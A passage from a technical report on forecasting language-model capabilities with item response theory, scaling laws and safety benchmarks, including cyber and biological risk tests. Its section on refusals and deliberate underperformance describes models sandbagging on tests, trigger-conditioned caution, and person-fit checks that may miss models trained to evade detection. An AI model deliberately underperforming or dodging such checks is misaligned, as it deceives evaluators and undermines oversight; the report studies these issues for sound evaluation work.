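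The supplement to the 2026 version in *Nature*, also by Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2026), adds some simpler rivals. One of them is a single rating from 1 to 5, which GPT-4o gave when asked how difficult it thought the question was. These are the average AUCs, with more weight on the more accurate language models:

| Predictor uses | New items, familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
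| All 19 numbers | 0.839 | 0.810 | 0.747 |
| The six most useful numbers | 0.811 | 0.784 | 0.742 |
| Unusualness, length and guessability | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |
| One difficulty rating | 0.729 | 0.704 | 0.699 |
| Question text (fine-tuned Llama) | 0.840 | 0.788 | 0.692 |
| Question text (word vectors) | 0.805 | 0.740 | 0.480 |

(For the single rating, the supplement seems to have swapped the labels "new tasks" and "new benchmarks". The table follows the comparison figures printed beside them.)

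The ratings clearly transfer better than the text-based methods, and the probabilities predicted from them were also more accurate. On new benchmarks, predictions from the 19 numbers differed from actual success rates by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned Llama.

It's less clear that the 18 separate scales are responsible. On familiar tasks, they beat the single difficulty rating by 0.11. On new benchmarks, where a general set of abilities ought to be most useful, the gap is only 0.05, and six numbers did nearly as well as 19. For the two largest DeepSeek models in the study, the single rating did slightly better than the full set (0.703 against 0.691, and 0.710 against 0.703).

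The other scales may still be meaningful. The 20 benchmarks contain few questions that require spatial reasoning or an understanding of other minds, so scales for those abilities had little chance to help. A bank that needed a model to negotiate a lease might find them essential, but we can't tell from the results so far.

The word-vector method did worse than chance on new benchmarks, with an AUC of 0.389 for Llama 3.1 405B. The way the test withholds benchmarks could cause this. Suppose a model scores 90% on one benchmark and 30% on another of the same size, and a predictor learns only average accuracy. It predicts 30% for the easy benchmark after training on the hard one, and 90% for the hard benchmark after training on the easy one. Pooling the two sets of predictions gives an AUC of 0.19.

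The same arithmetic can make a good method look better than it is. A predictor that could tell which benchmark was easier, but couldn't distinguish between any two questions in the same benchmark, would have an AUC of 0.81. Some of the 0.747 may therefore come from recognising which benchmarks are easy or hard, rather than which questions are. The AUC within each benchmark would be more useful to someone interested in a single new benchmark.

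Zhou and colleagues also tested a formula that does use the ability profile. It takes the gap between ability $a_k$ and demand $d_k$ on each scale, turns it into a probability, and averages the results together with the chance $g$ of a lucky guess:

$$S=\left(\frac{1}{19}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{18}\sigma(a_k-d_k)^r+g^{\,r}\right]\right)^{1/r}$$

The number $r$ controls how far a strength can make up for a weakness. With only two scales and no guessing, an ability 2 levels above the demand on one scale gives a probability of 0.88, and an ability 2 levels below the demand on the other gives 0.12. Setting $r=1$ gives their ordinary average, 0.50. As $r$ approaches 0, the result falls to 0.32, and when $r$ is very negative, it approaches the lower probability, 0.12, much like the conjunctive rule in DINA.

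Of the three values tried, 0.25 gave the best AUC, 0.757. The random forest reached 0.839 on new items from familiar tasks. An ability profile is easy to read on a chart, but a model that learns directly from the answers predicts noticeably better.

### A baseline that has to score 0.50

Predictions from skill labels also need a fair baseline. To test the 35 mathematical abilities in *Beyond Scores*, Zhang and colleagues withheld a random tenth of each benchmark's items, repeated this ten times, and predicted the withheld answers with an average AUC above 0.81. They also estimated abilities on one of three benchmarks and predicted the answers on another. The average AUC for each of the six pairings was between 0.77 and 0.81. The baselines, one-ability IRT and overall accuracy, both had an AUC of exactly 0.500, which is chance level.

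As explained earlier, those baselines could only have scored 0.5. For one-ability IRT, Zhang and colleagues set the difficulty of every new item to 0.5 and its discrimination to 1, then calculated the AUC separately for each language model. Each model therefore had the same predicted chance of success on every new item, which gives an AUC of 0.5 even if a single ability explained every answer perfectly.

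The 35-ability model gets the same fixed difficulties, but its predictions can still vary between items because different items list different abilities. Some of that variation may not reflect differences between models. Suppose every model gets 80% of calculation questions and 40% of accounting questions right, and a test contains equal numbers of each. Giving every model the same profile, with calculation high and accounting low, produces an AUC of 0.71. The estimated abilities would then reflect how hard each topic is.

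We would need the AUC of an average profile to know how much the individual profiles add. In SkillEval's test on new models, individual profiles added about 0.01. Zhang and colleagues show that their estimates agree across three benchmarks. Of the 19 abilities with enough items in all three, 14 had rank correlations above 0.5 for every pair. But a general factor would also produce such correlations, since a model that is good at everything will rank high on each ability in each benchmark.

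### Ranking models and ranking questions

A bank might ask which of several models is most likely to handle the lease review, or which parts of it model C can handle. These questions require different predictions, which Shang, Tang and He (2026) measured separately in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*.

Their method is a form of multidimensional IRT in which an embedding of the question's text replaces the skill map. The log-odds that model $i$ answers question $j$ correctly are

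$$\alpha_i+\mathbf{u}_i^\top\phi(\mathbf{e}_j)$$

where $\alpha_i$ is the model's baseline level, $\mathbf{u}_i$ its list of latent abilities and $\mathbf{e}_j$ the embedding. They first fit latent properties of the questions to the answers, then train a neural network, $\phi$, to predict those properties from the text. A new question needs only its text.

The study used 11 test scenarios, such as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, with between 436 and 29,407 questions each. For each scenario, it fitted a model on four fifths of the questions, then used that model to predict results on the remaining fifth and on the other ten scenarios.

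Within a scenario, the method ranked models well on a given question and ranked questions well for a given model. It was consistently better at ranking models than average accuracy or a one-ability model that also used the text. The results were mixed when it was compared with a plain regression on the embeddings, which has no latent abilities, so the text may contribute more to the predictions than the latent abilities do.

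In a different scenario, the ranking of models sometimes remained accurate, but the accuracy of the question ranking fell most of the way to chance. We would expect roughly this pattern from a strong general factor. If some models are better at nearly everything, an analyst can use results from a trivia quiz to rank them on a mathematics question, but not to tell which mathematics questions are hard.

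Shang and colleagues summarise each set of AUCs by its 90th percentile instead of its average, which greatly affects how the results should be interpreted. Suppose 30 models answer every question and only three get a particular one right. With so few right answers, random predictions would have an AUC above about 0.73 one time in ten. A high 90th percentile for ranking models is therefore weak evidence unless it beats a baseline calculated in the same way. The choice also makes the bad result for ranking questions in a new scenario worse, because a 90th percentile close to 0.5 means that the predictions are no better than chance for nearly nine models in ten.

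The AUCs in *General Scales* also measure how well a method ranks questions for one model, and they averaged 0.747 on new benchmarks. But Zhou and colleagues trained on many benchmarks at once, while Shang and colleagues trained on a single scenario. A predictor trained only on trivia questions has no chance to learn what makes mathematics hard. If pooling benchmarks raised the AUC in *General Scales*, it would widen the gap further.

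### A new model on old questions

Predictions can be much more accurate if other models have already been run on the test. In *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) predicted language models' scores on 112 held-out tasks with an average error of less than 7 percentage points, after asking each model only 16 questions.

They collected answers from 65 models to 109,564 items in 163 tasks. In each of 20 random splits, they used 55 models for training and 10 for testing. Their formula gives every model a general ability that affects all items, plus further abilities that affect items to different degrees:

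$$P=\sigma\big(\alpha_x(\theta_{g}+\boldsymbol\theta^\top\mathbf{k}_x-\delta_x)\big)$$

Here $\theta_g$ is the general ability, $\boldsymbol\theta$ holds the other abilities and $\mathbf{k}_x$ contains item $x$'s loadings on them. The item's difficulty is $\delta_x$ and its discrimination is $\alpha_x$. The test then adapts to each new model:

1. Fit all the item parameters to the 55 training models' answers.
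2. Start with the average abilities of those models.
3. Ask the question whose answer should most reduce the uncertainty about scores on the target tasks.
4. Update the estimated abilities and choose the next question.

Other things being equal, the most informative questions are those a model has about an even chance of answering correctly. The information in an answer is proportional to $P(1-P)$, where $P$ is the chance of a correct answer. This is 0.25 for a 50% chance and about 0.05 for a 95% chance. Some questions also use far more tokens (word fragments) than others, because they are long or need long answers. When Krumdick and colleagues took this into account, the number of tokens needed to reach a 7-point error fell from 141,000 to 22,000.

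Part of the remaining error is unavoidable because the measured score on each task comes from 128 questions. If a model's true success rate is 70%, chance alone moves its score on 128 questions by about 3 points on average.

However, the 112 tasks were "held out" only for the model under test. The 55 training models had already answered questions from all of them, and the method used those answers to estimate each item's difficulty and loadings. In the table at the start of the section, this is a test on a new model, not a new benchmark. The method couldn't predict how a model would do on the lease review until other models had tried it.

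Sixteen answers are also far too few to measure many separate skills. The method works because a single factor accounts for almost 70% of the variance in these data. With 16 questions, a version with only one ability did about as well on average as one with several. The extra abilities helped with larger samples, and with 128 questions they reduced the error on every task.

The random splits put models from the same period in both the training and test sets, so the test models weren't a later generation. Krumdick and colleagues also left models built for extended reasoning out of the main analysis. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6, which wasn't in their dataset, on eight held-out tasks with different amounts of reasoning, and saw no significant loss of accuracy. This result is encouraging, but it covers only one model and a small number of tasks.

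### Models stronger than any in the data

A later generation adds the problem of extrapolation. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed one solution in 2024 with *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*. Ordinary scaling laws relate performance to the computing power used in training, and researchers usually have to train a series of models to fit one. Observational scaling laws use existing models from many developers instead. They have three parts:

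1. Principal component analysis reduces each model's scores on standard benchmarks to a few general capabilities.
2. Within each family of models, these capabilities rise in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute.
3. An S-shaped curve relates the capabilities to success on a harder task.

Suppose three existing models have capabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and they succeed on 2%, 5% and 12% of a set of agent tasks. These results fit the curve $\sigma(2\theta-4)$. A model with a capability of 3 should then succeed on 88% of the tasks. The rise from 12% to 88% follows the steep part of this smooth curve, even though it looks like a sudden leap.

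But low scores contain little information about how steep the curve is. The curve $\sigma(1.5\theta-3.5)$ predicts 3%, 6% and 12% for the same three models. With 100 tasks, we couldn't tell the two curves apart, yet the new one forecasts 73% instead of 88%.

Zhou and colleagues point out another restriction. Observational scaling laws forecast a model's average score on a benchmark that the analysis already covers. For new models in the families already studied, they make this forecast from compute. They don't predict answers to individual questions, and they need earlier models' results on the benchmark. Kearns's tests, which trained on the weaker 80% of models and predicted the strongest 20%, have the same structure.

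In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (February 2025), Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues made a public forecast that can be checked against later results. They predicted a model's Chatbot Arena rating from its release date, then its success on agent benchmarks from that rating. They forecast that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified, and that agents with little work on their prompts and tools would solve 54%.

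By the end of 2025, the best published results were around 81%, and the strongest models solved about 74% in a deliberately minimal scaffold. The forecasts were about 6 points too high for the best agents and about 20 points too low for simple agents, though the comparison for simple agents is approximate because that forecast was based on a different scaffold. The forecasters had warned that they might be too conservative because their method ignored recent gains from letting models reason for longer.

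The forecast gap between the best agents and simple ones was 33 points, but the actual gap was about 7. An analyst could have extrapolated the general trend quite well and still badly misjudged how much the scaffold would matter. Scaffolds came to matter less because of a new way of training models, so past data contained little evidence of the change.

Reasoning models were also harder to predict in *General Scales*. Between familiar tasks and new benchmarks, the AUC fell from 0.882 to 0.826 for GPT-4o and from 0.853 to 0.710 for o1, an early reasoning model. Zhou and colleagues think such drops probably occur mainly because the training data cover too few of the possible combinations of demands. They add that the benchmarks contain very few questions hard enough to challenge strong models such as o1.

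### When the questions get too easy

When a benchmark runs out of hard questions, every method in this section is affected. Suppose an AI model gets half of a benchmark's 500 questions right. In a Rasch model where all the questions are equally difficult, the standard error of the AI model's estimated ability is about 0.09. If it gets 97% right, the standard error is 0.26, nearly three times as large. A few mislabelled answers would add to the problem, since only 15 questions separate the AI model from a perfect score.

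Epoch AI's Capabilities Index deals with this by linking many benchmarks. It uses the two-parameter formula from the start of the report, with a whole benchmark in place of an item:

$$\text{score}_{mb}=\sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m-D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the model's capability, $D_b$ the benchmark's difficulty and $\alpha_b$ its slope. An old model and a new one may have no benchmark in common, because the old one would fail the current benchmarks and the new one would get nearly full marks on the old ones. The index can still place all these models on one scale if models in between have results on both old and current benchmarks.

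This lets an analyst follow a trend across model generations and extend it to guess the next model's capability. Converting that capability into a benchmark score still requires the benchmark's difficulty and slope, which are estimated from models already tested on it. The index also gives each model only one number, so if a new generation gets much better at calculation and no better at accounting, the index can only show a moderate improvement at both.

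*General Scales* has a similar problem at the top of its scales. When fitting each curve, Zhou and colleagues assume that success falls to zero by an imaginary level 20, and they give this assumption half the weight of the fit. If a future model answered everything up to level 5 correctly, a steep curve that crosses 50% at level 7 would fit its results almost perfectly, and so would one that crosses at level 18. The results therefore wouldn't show how far the model's ability was above the range of the test.

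Zhou and colleagues suggest adding harder questions and a further set of rubrics for levels 5 to 10+. These rubrics would apply only to items already rated 5+, so earlier ratings would stay valid. For this to work, a step from 7 to 8 has to mean the same as a step from 2 to 3, but *General Scales* defines the original levels only loosely, using a rule of thumb based on how rare it is for a person to succeed.

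*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026) tries to replace the rule of thumb with data. It starts from questions with known human results and uses language models to help adjust those results for who took the test, which gives an estimated success rate $p$ for the whole world population. It then converts that rate to a level. The original rule of thumb was roughly

$$L=\log_B\!\left(\frac{\sqrt B}{p}\right)$$

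With a base of 10, a question that one person in a thousand can answer is at level 3.5, and the share of people who can answer falls tenfold with each further level. A question that only one person alive could answer would be at about level 10.4. Human success rates can't define levels above that, so a scale for models that go further would have to be based on something else.

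## Safety tests and dangerous capabilities

Safety evaluators have to distinguish capability, which is what a model can do when it tries, from propensity, which is what it tends to do. A model that gets a mathematics question wrong has usually tried and failed, but one that gives a useless answer to a question about hacking may have been able to answer it and refused.

A response matrix records whether a model completed each task, but doesn't separate refusals from failed attempts. If a model tries a share $t$ of the tasks and succeeds at a share $c$ of those it tries, its score is $t\times c$. A model that could complete 90% of a set of hacking tasks but refuses four out of five scores 18%, the same as a model that never refuses but can complete only 18% of them. IRT would give the two models similarly low ability estimates, although anyone who got round the first model's refusals would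 have a far more capable assistant.

### Safety scores that follow general capability

In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) measured how closely safety benchmarks track general capability. They tested 26 chat models on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Each model's capability score was its score on the first principal component of these results, which captured 71% of the variance. They calculated the rank correlation between the capability scores and a range of safety scores, each oriented so that higher means safer.

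| Safety test | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat refusals | −0.31 |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text adventure games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −0.67 |
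| WMDP (biology) | *Lacking* hazardous knowledge | −0.88 |

Scores on about half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Ren and colleagues worry that a developer could train a bigger model and advertise its higher scores as progress on safety, which they call safetywashing.

In their ethics results, scores on the test of moral knowledge rose with capability, while scores on the tests of behaviour didn't. But they warn against classifying a test by its description. For example, scores on BBQ, a test of social bias, had a correlation of 0.77 with capability when the passage contained the answer, but −0.37 when it left the answer open.

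The WMDP result matters most for forecasting dangerous capabilities. A correlation of −0.88 is as useful for prediction as one of 0.88, and the correlations for the chemistry and cybersecurity parts were −0.81 and −0.86. An analyst who knew only a model's general capability could have estimated its hazardous knowledge fairly well. Training compute predicted that knowledge just as well, so scale may be the cause of both general capability and hazardous knowledge.

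Capability was a much worse predictor of how a model would respond to jailbreaks. The correlation across 26 models was −0.31, with a 95% interval from roughly −0.6 to 0.1, so we can't tell whether more capable models were easier to jailbreak or no different.

### Safety and reasoning inside one benchmark

Ren and colleagues worked with whole-benchmark scores, whereas *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the non-profit AI research institute Ai2, applies multidimensional IRT to 100 open-weight models' answers to more than 34,000 individual questions from 16 benchmarks. Without using labels for what each benchmark was supposed to measure, the method found two main dimensions, which Ai2 calls general reasoning and safety.

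| Benchmark | Correlation with reasoning | Correlation with safety |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 0.97 | 0.21 |
| HarmBench (harmful requests) | 0.32 | 0.90 |
| WildJailbreak (mostly jailbreaks) | 0.14 | 0.90 |
| XSTest (harmful and harmless requests) | 0.46 | 0.53 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| WMDP (lack of hazardous knowledge) | −0.89 | −0.21 |

(The published safety correlations have the opposite sign, presumably because the direction of a latent axis is arbitrary.)

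The WMDP result closely matches the one from 2024. A model may score low on BBQ because it couldn't follow the question rather than because it relied on a stereotype.

Some benchmarks mix questions that are closely related to the safety dimension with questions that are less so. In WildJailbreak, success on the 2,000 harmful prompts was associated with the safety dimension, while success on the 250 harmless prompts, which check for excessive refusal, was associated more with reasoning. In HarmBench, requests for phishing emails were closely related to safety, but requests for copyrighted song lyrics were much less so. The average score on such a benchmark can therefore rise for different reasons in different models.

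BenchMIRT correctly predicted 79% of held-out answers, compared with 70% for a baseline that assumes a model does equally well on every question in a benchmark. Like the baselines in *Beyond Scores*, this one ignores which questions are hard, so beating it doesn't show that the two dimensions helped. The plain benchmark average was slightly better than BenchMIRT at ranking models on held-out questions.

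Ai2 repeated the analysis and got the same two dimensions, but it used the same models and benchmarks. All the models date from March 2025 or earlier, and Ai2 says a different mix of benchmarks could give different dimensions.

### Three factors or three ways of scoring

Safety itself separates into more than one factor when the data include no reasoning benchmarks. In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) collected answers from 192 models to eight safety benchmarks with 5,255 items in total. They fitted the two-parameter formula to each benchmark separately, counting a response as correct if it earned credit on that benchmark. This gave each model one ability score per benchmark. They then ran a factor analysis on these scores for the 134 models with complete data.

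One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88, and three factors explained 77%, with a CFI of 0.97. No model met the usual RMSEA standard for a close fit.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, but they are confident only that there are at least two. One version of parallel analysis kept three factors and another kept two, and a separate analysis of the individual items did not settle the choice. The high CFI is weak evidence for the third factor because the three-factor solution uses 21 free parameters to reproduce only 28 correlations.

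The names are also open to doubt, because the factors line up with the scoring methods:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Scoring method | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Refusing harmful requests | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Answering harmless requests that look harmful | Language model | Refusal strictness (reversed) |
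| Do-Not-Answer | Refusing harmful requests | Classifier | Truthfulness |
| TruthfulQA | Giving truthful answers | Text-similarity model | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Refusing harmful requests | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Handling health requests that could be harmful in context | Matching set phrases | Contextual harm |

AdvBench shares a factor with the only other benchmark scored by matching phrases, and every benchmark scored by a language model is on the first factor. Grouping the benchmarks by content would instead put AdvBench and Do-Not-Answer with HarmBench. With only eight benchmarks, this pattern could be a coincidence. But a model that words its refusals unusually could lose points on both phrase-matching tests, which would make their scores correlate even if they measure different things. Scoring all the saved responses with the same judge would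 show how much of the third factor remains.

The refusal factor has better support. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89, and both correlated at about −0.7 with OR-Bench-Hard. So the models that refused harmful requests more often also tended to refuse harmless ones more often.

An average safety score hides this trade-off. A model that refuses everything would score 100% on HarmBench and 0% on OR-Bench-Hard, a model that answers everything would score the reverse, and both would average 50%. When Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reversed the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging it with HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, the model ranking recovered from 25 well-chosen items had a correlation of 0.96 with the full ranking, compared with 0.79 without the reversal.

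### Shorter safety tests

Many safety items provide little information because nearly every model passes them. Three tests of 25 items each, less than 2% of the full set, were enough to estimate the three abilities. For refusal strictness, the short test ranked held-out models in nearly the same order as the full set, with a correlation of 0.94, but 25 random items gave 0.90. The gain over random items was larger for truthfulness (0.83 against 0.67) and very small for contextual harm (0.89 against 0.87).

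Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues found in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* that adaptive testing cut the number of responses by at least 80% on benchmarks where it could reproduce the full ranking with a correlation above 0.9.

A short test has the same flaws as the long one. *How should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) reports that 79% of safety benchmarks measure safety only as a pass or fail rate, without accounting for how severe the failures are. A model that fails ten items gets the same rate whether it was rude ten times or provided working malware ten times.

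### Refusals and deliberate underperformance

Evaluators can count visible refusals separately from wrong answers, but this is harder when the provider's filter blocks a request before the model answers. *FUSE* (2026) separates such silent blocking from refusals in tests of 12 commercial models on chemical and biological questions. For one model, the filter blocked up to 78.6% of requests. At that rate, if the model knew the answers to 90% of the questions, an evaluator who counted blocked requests as wrong would record a score of about 19%.

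In those tests, models with similar knowledge differed greatly in how well the deployed service resisted misuse. Better resistance also didn't mean that the harmful answers that got through were less severe. A low score can therefore reflect the service on the day of the test while providing very little evidence about the underlying model, which matters if someone steals the model or the provider changes its filter.

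A model might also recognise a test and deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. IRT offers a partial check called person fit. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of passing an easy item and a 10% chance of passing a hard one. It then has an 81% chance of passing the easy item and failing the hard one, but only a 1% chance of doing the reverse. A long run of such reversals is therefore suspicious, even if the total score looks normal.

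To test this, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. The instruction covered only one category of harm in some runs, applied only when a trigger phrase appeared in others, and covered every item in others still. At a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of ordinary models, person fit flagged 90% of the runs limited to one category and 97% of those with a trigger. It flagged only 35% of the runs where the instruction covered every item, because their results looked like those of an ordinary, stricter model.

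Comparing a model's ability with an earlier estimate caught 84% of the uniform cases. But that estimate must come from when the model was behaving normally, and evaluators have no such estimate for a new model that has underperformed from the start.

Even with the good detection rates, a flag is hard to interpret. Suppose 10 out of 1,000 models underperform selectively. Person fit would flag about 9 of them, along with 99 ordinary models, so only about 8% of the flagged models would be underperforming. The experiment made models look safer on a test of refusals, which isn't quite the same as hiding a skill. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues say that models trained to evade detection might be harder to catch than models following a prompt.

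### Hacking ability rises, with a jump

Cybersecurity provides the best data on how dangerous capabilities grow, because evaluators can let a model attack a simulated network. The UK's AI Security Institute has a test of this kind, called The Last Ones, with 32 steps that end in the takeover of a company network. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, bring together results for six models:

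| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Full takeovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | February 2026 | about 11 | 0 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

(GPT-4o had a budget of 10 million tokens and the others had 100 million.)

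The average number of steps completed rose well before any model finished, so partial progress showed early improvement that the success rate did not show. Performance also rose steadily with the logarithm of the token budget. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved it by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A model's failure at one budget is therefore weak evidence about what it could do with a larger one.

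Models that complete the same number of steps on average can finish at different rates. If the steps were independent and equally hard, an average of 11 steps would mean that 8% of runs finish, and an average of 16 would mean 22%. The chance of no takeovers in the 35 runs by the two Opus models and GPT-5.3 Codex would then be about 1%. It's more likely that a few steps were much harder than the rest. Anterola and colleagues report that the main bottlenecks were moving between machines and getting data out.

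The two strongest models have the same average but different numbers of takeovers. With ten runs each, that difference could easily be due to chance. The figures for Mythos Preview are also odd. If six runs reached step 32 and the average was 22, the other four averaged only about seven steps. Anterola and colleagues mention an earlier evaluation with three takeovers instead of six, so the average may come from that evaluation.

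Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen cyber benchmarks into one index, using a variant of the method behind its general index. Mythos Preview arrived in April 2026, about 7 months before the trend since early 2025 would have reached its score, with a 90% interval of 3 to 13 months.

That index mostly measures exploit development, which means turning a known weakness into a working attack. Finding the weakness is a different skill, and in June 2026 Epoch AI knew of no benchmark for it that was still hard enough for the best models. After the release of Mythos Preview, 21 large organisations recorded a sharp rise in serious vulnerabilities, with May's count 262% above the 2025 baseline. But Anthropic had also committed up to $100 million in usage credits to the search. On the heavily checked curl library, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability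 and raised four false alarms. The public evidence wasn't enough to distinguish better skill at finding weaknesses from the effect of more money spent looking for them.

Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* has since described the index in more detail. The index now includes 34 cyber benchmarks from outside the general index. Because of how its scores are scaled, it can reveal a sudden jump in cyber ability but not whether cyber ability has grown faster than general ability over the long run. It also estimates cyber ability from cyber tests, so it doesn't resolve the harder question of whether we could predict that ability from mathematics and coding scores alone.

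These tests become outdated quickly. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) reports that companies replaced their cyber benchmarks in the summer of 2026 because models had become too capable for them.

### Biological results are less regular

In biology, scores on written tests have risen much more smoothly than measures of practical help, which researchers call uplift. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) reviews two experiments with very different results. In one, novices with a language model were 4.16 times as accurate on digital biology tasks as novices with only the internet. In the other, a randomised trial with 153 people, language models from mid-2025 didn't significantly improve novices' ability to complete tasks in a real laboratory, although those with the models made slightly more progress on intermediate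 steps.

A written test can't measure whether someone has the practical skill to carry out a procedure. The Virology Capabilities Test consists of questions about problems in the laboratory. In the original study, the leading model scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. Chan and colleagues caution that this result doesn't show that the model can complete a whole experiment.

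Biological forecasts are also much harder to check than cyber forecasts. Anterola and colleagues point out that sophisticated biological attacks have been too rare to provide a success rate for calibrating a model. Experts can estimate the probability of each stage of an attack, but nobody can compare those estimates with outcomes.

### Predicting uplift from benchmark scores

Trials with human participants can take months, and a new model may appear before they finish. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, suggest using past trials to forecast the results of new ones. They define uplift as

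$$U=\frac{\text{performance with AI}}{\text{performance without AI}}$$

and propose a regression on benchmark scores:

$$U\approx\beta_1B_1+\beta_2B_2+\dots+\beta_nB_n$$

Each $B$ is a model's score on one benchmark, and each $\beta$ is how much uplift changes with that score. Biology and cybersecurity would have different benchmarks. Evaluators would run human trials only for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift crosses a threshold.

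The figures that Anterola and colleagues collected allow a crude test. Claude Opus 4 scored about 35% on the virology test and had an uplift of 1.82 in Anthropic's trial with experts. Claude Opus 4.5 scored about 38% and had an uplift of 1.97. Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 42%, and a straight line through the first two points predicts an uplift of 2.17 for it, above Anthropic's preset threshold of 2. But the evaluators judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5, and it made more critical errors.

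Two points are far too few for a regression, and the published ratios have no confidence intervals. Opus 4.6 may also have recognised the trial and deliberately underperformed. A better regression would need better data than developers have published, because it can't predict uplift more precisely than the trials measure it. The nine trials that Vaccaro and colleagues list used different tasks, and the reports often omit the number of participants. For one planning task, Anthropic reported a ratio of 2.1 in the system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then 1.5 for the same model in a later card.

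The ratio also depends on how hard the task is without help. If people get 50% right unaided, uplift can't exceed 2, however good the model is, whereas it can reach 10 if they get 10% right. Pooling trials with different baselines would mix the effects of the model and the task. Predicting the two success rates separately would avoid this.

The trial may also not resemble the real danger. Researchers can't ethically ask people to carry out an attack, so they use safer proxy tasks. Vaccaro and colleagues propose accepting a proxy if uplift on it correlates at 0.25 or higher with uplift on the target task. This is a low threshold, since a correlation of 0.25 explains only about 6% of the variance.

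### Capability indices in developers' risk judgements

Developers have begun to use general indices in their safety assessments. Anthropic used a version of Epoch AI's index to track the pace of progress, according to *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a page of notes on the company's system card for Claude Mythos Preview. The internal version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, according to another page of the notes, *Epoch AI*. Few results link the private benchmarks to the public ones, so outsiders can't compare the internal scores with Epoch AI's.

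An index can show that a model is unexpectedly strong and needs closer testing, but not easily that it has crossed a danger threshold, because developers define those thresholds by particular abilities or harms. For example, the "High" cyber threshold in OpenAI's 2025 framework includes automating complete operations against reasonably well-defended targets. Google DeepMind's threshold refers to additional expected harm at severe scale. Translating an index score into either threshold requires assumptions about attackers, defences and who has access to the model.

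A general index may also give low scores to highly specialised models that are very capable in their own field, as Epoch AI warns. For example, a model trained only to design proteins could pose a serious biological risk yet do badly on almost every benchmark in the index.

### From component skills to a whole task

Many dangerous tasks are chains in which every step has to succeed. By the chain rule of probability,

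$$P(\text{success})=p_1\times p_2\times\dots\times p_k$$

where each $p$ is the chance of completing a step, given that all the earlier steps have succeeded.

Suppose a task has five independent steps. In tests, a model succeeds at each of the first four 95% of the time, but nobody has measured the fifth, and its success rate could be anything from 5% to 95%. The probability of completing the first four steps is $0.95^4$, or about 0.81, so the chance of completing the whole task is between $0.81\times0.05\approx0.04$ and $0.81\times0.95\approx0.77$.

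More testing of the first four steps would hardly help, because the range would be 0.05 to 0.95 even if the model never failed at any of them. A skill map can help only if it shows that the fifth step needs skills already measured in other tasks and that those skills work the same way in the fifth step.

The low end of the range assumes a single attempt. If the attacker can try the fifth step ten times, independently and without being caught, the chance of succeeding at least once rises from 5% to 40%, and the chance of completing the whole task rises from 0.04 to 0.33. Alternative routes have a similar effect, so Anterola and colleagues warn against treating a stage as a single bottleneck when there are several ways through it.

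The steps also may not be independent. Suppose a model has a measured success rate of 0.95 on each of five steps. Multiplying the rates gives 0.77, which isn't far wrong, because the overall rate must be between 0.75 and 0.95, depending on how the failures overlap. If the rate on each step is 0.5, multiplying gives 0.03, but the true figure could be anything from 0 to 0.5. Multiplying component scores is least reliable for models that are mediocre at the components, and those are the models an early forecast has to use.

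Combining skills can also be difficult in itself. Press, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring and Narrowing the Compositionality Gap in Language Models*, asked GPT-3 models questions that join two facts, such as a celebrity's country of birth and that country's telephone code. Even when a model knew both facts, it got the combined question wrong about 40% of the time. Larger models knew more facts, but this failure rate didn't fall. It did fall when the models wrote out and answered the smaller questions first, as current reasoning models routinely do.

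Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) tested more open-ended combinations in *Skill-Mix*. They asked models to write a short text on a random topic, using several randomly chosen language skills, such as metaphor. A list of 100 skills gives about 75 million possible sets of five, so most of them can't have appeared in a model's training data. GPT-4 combined five skills reasonably well, while most other models of the time struggled with fewer.

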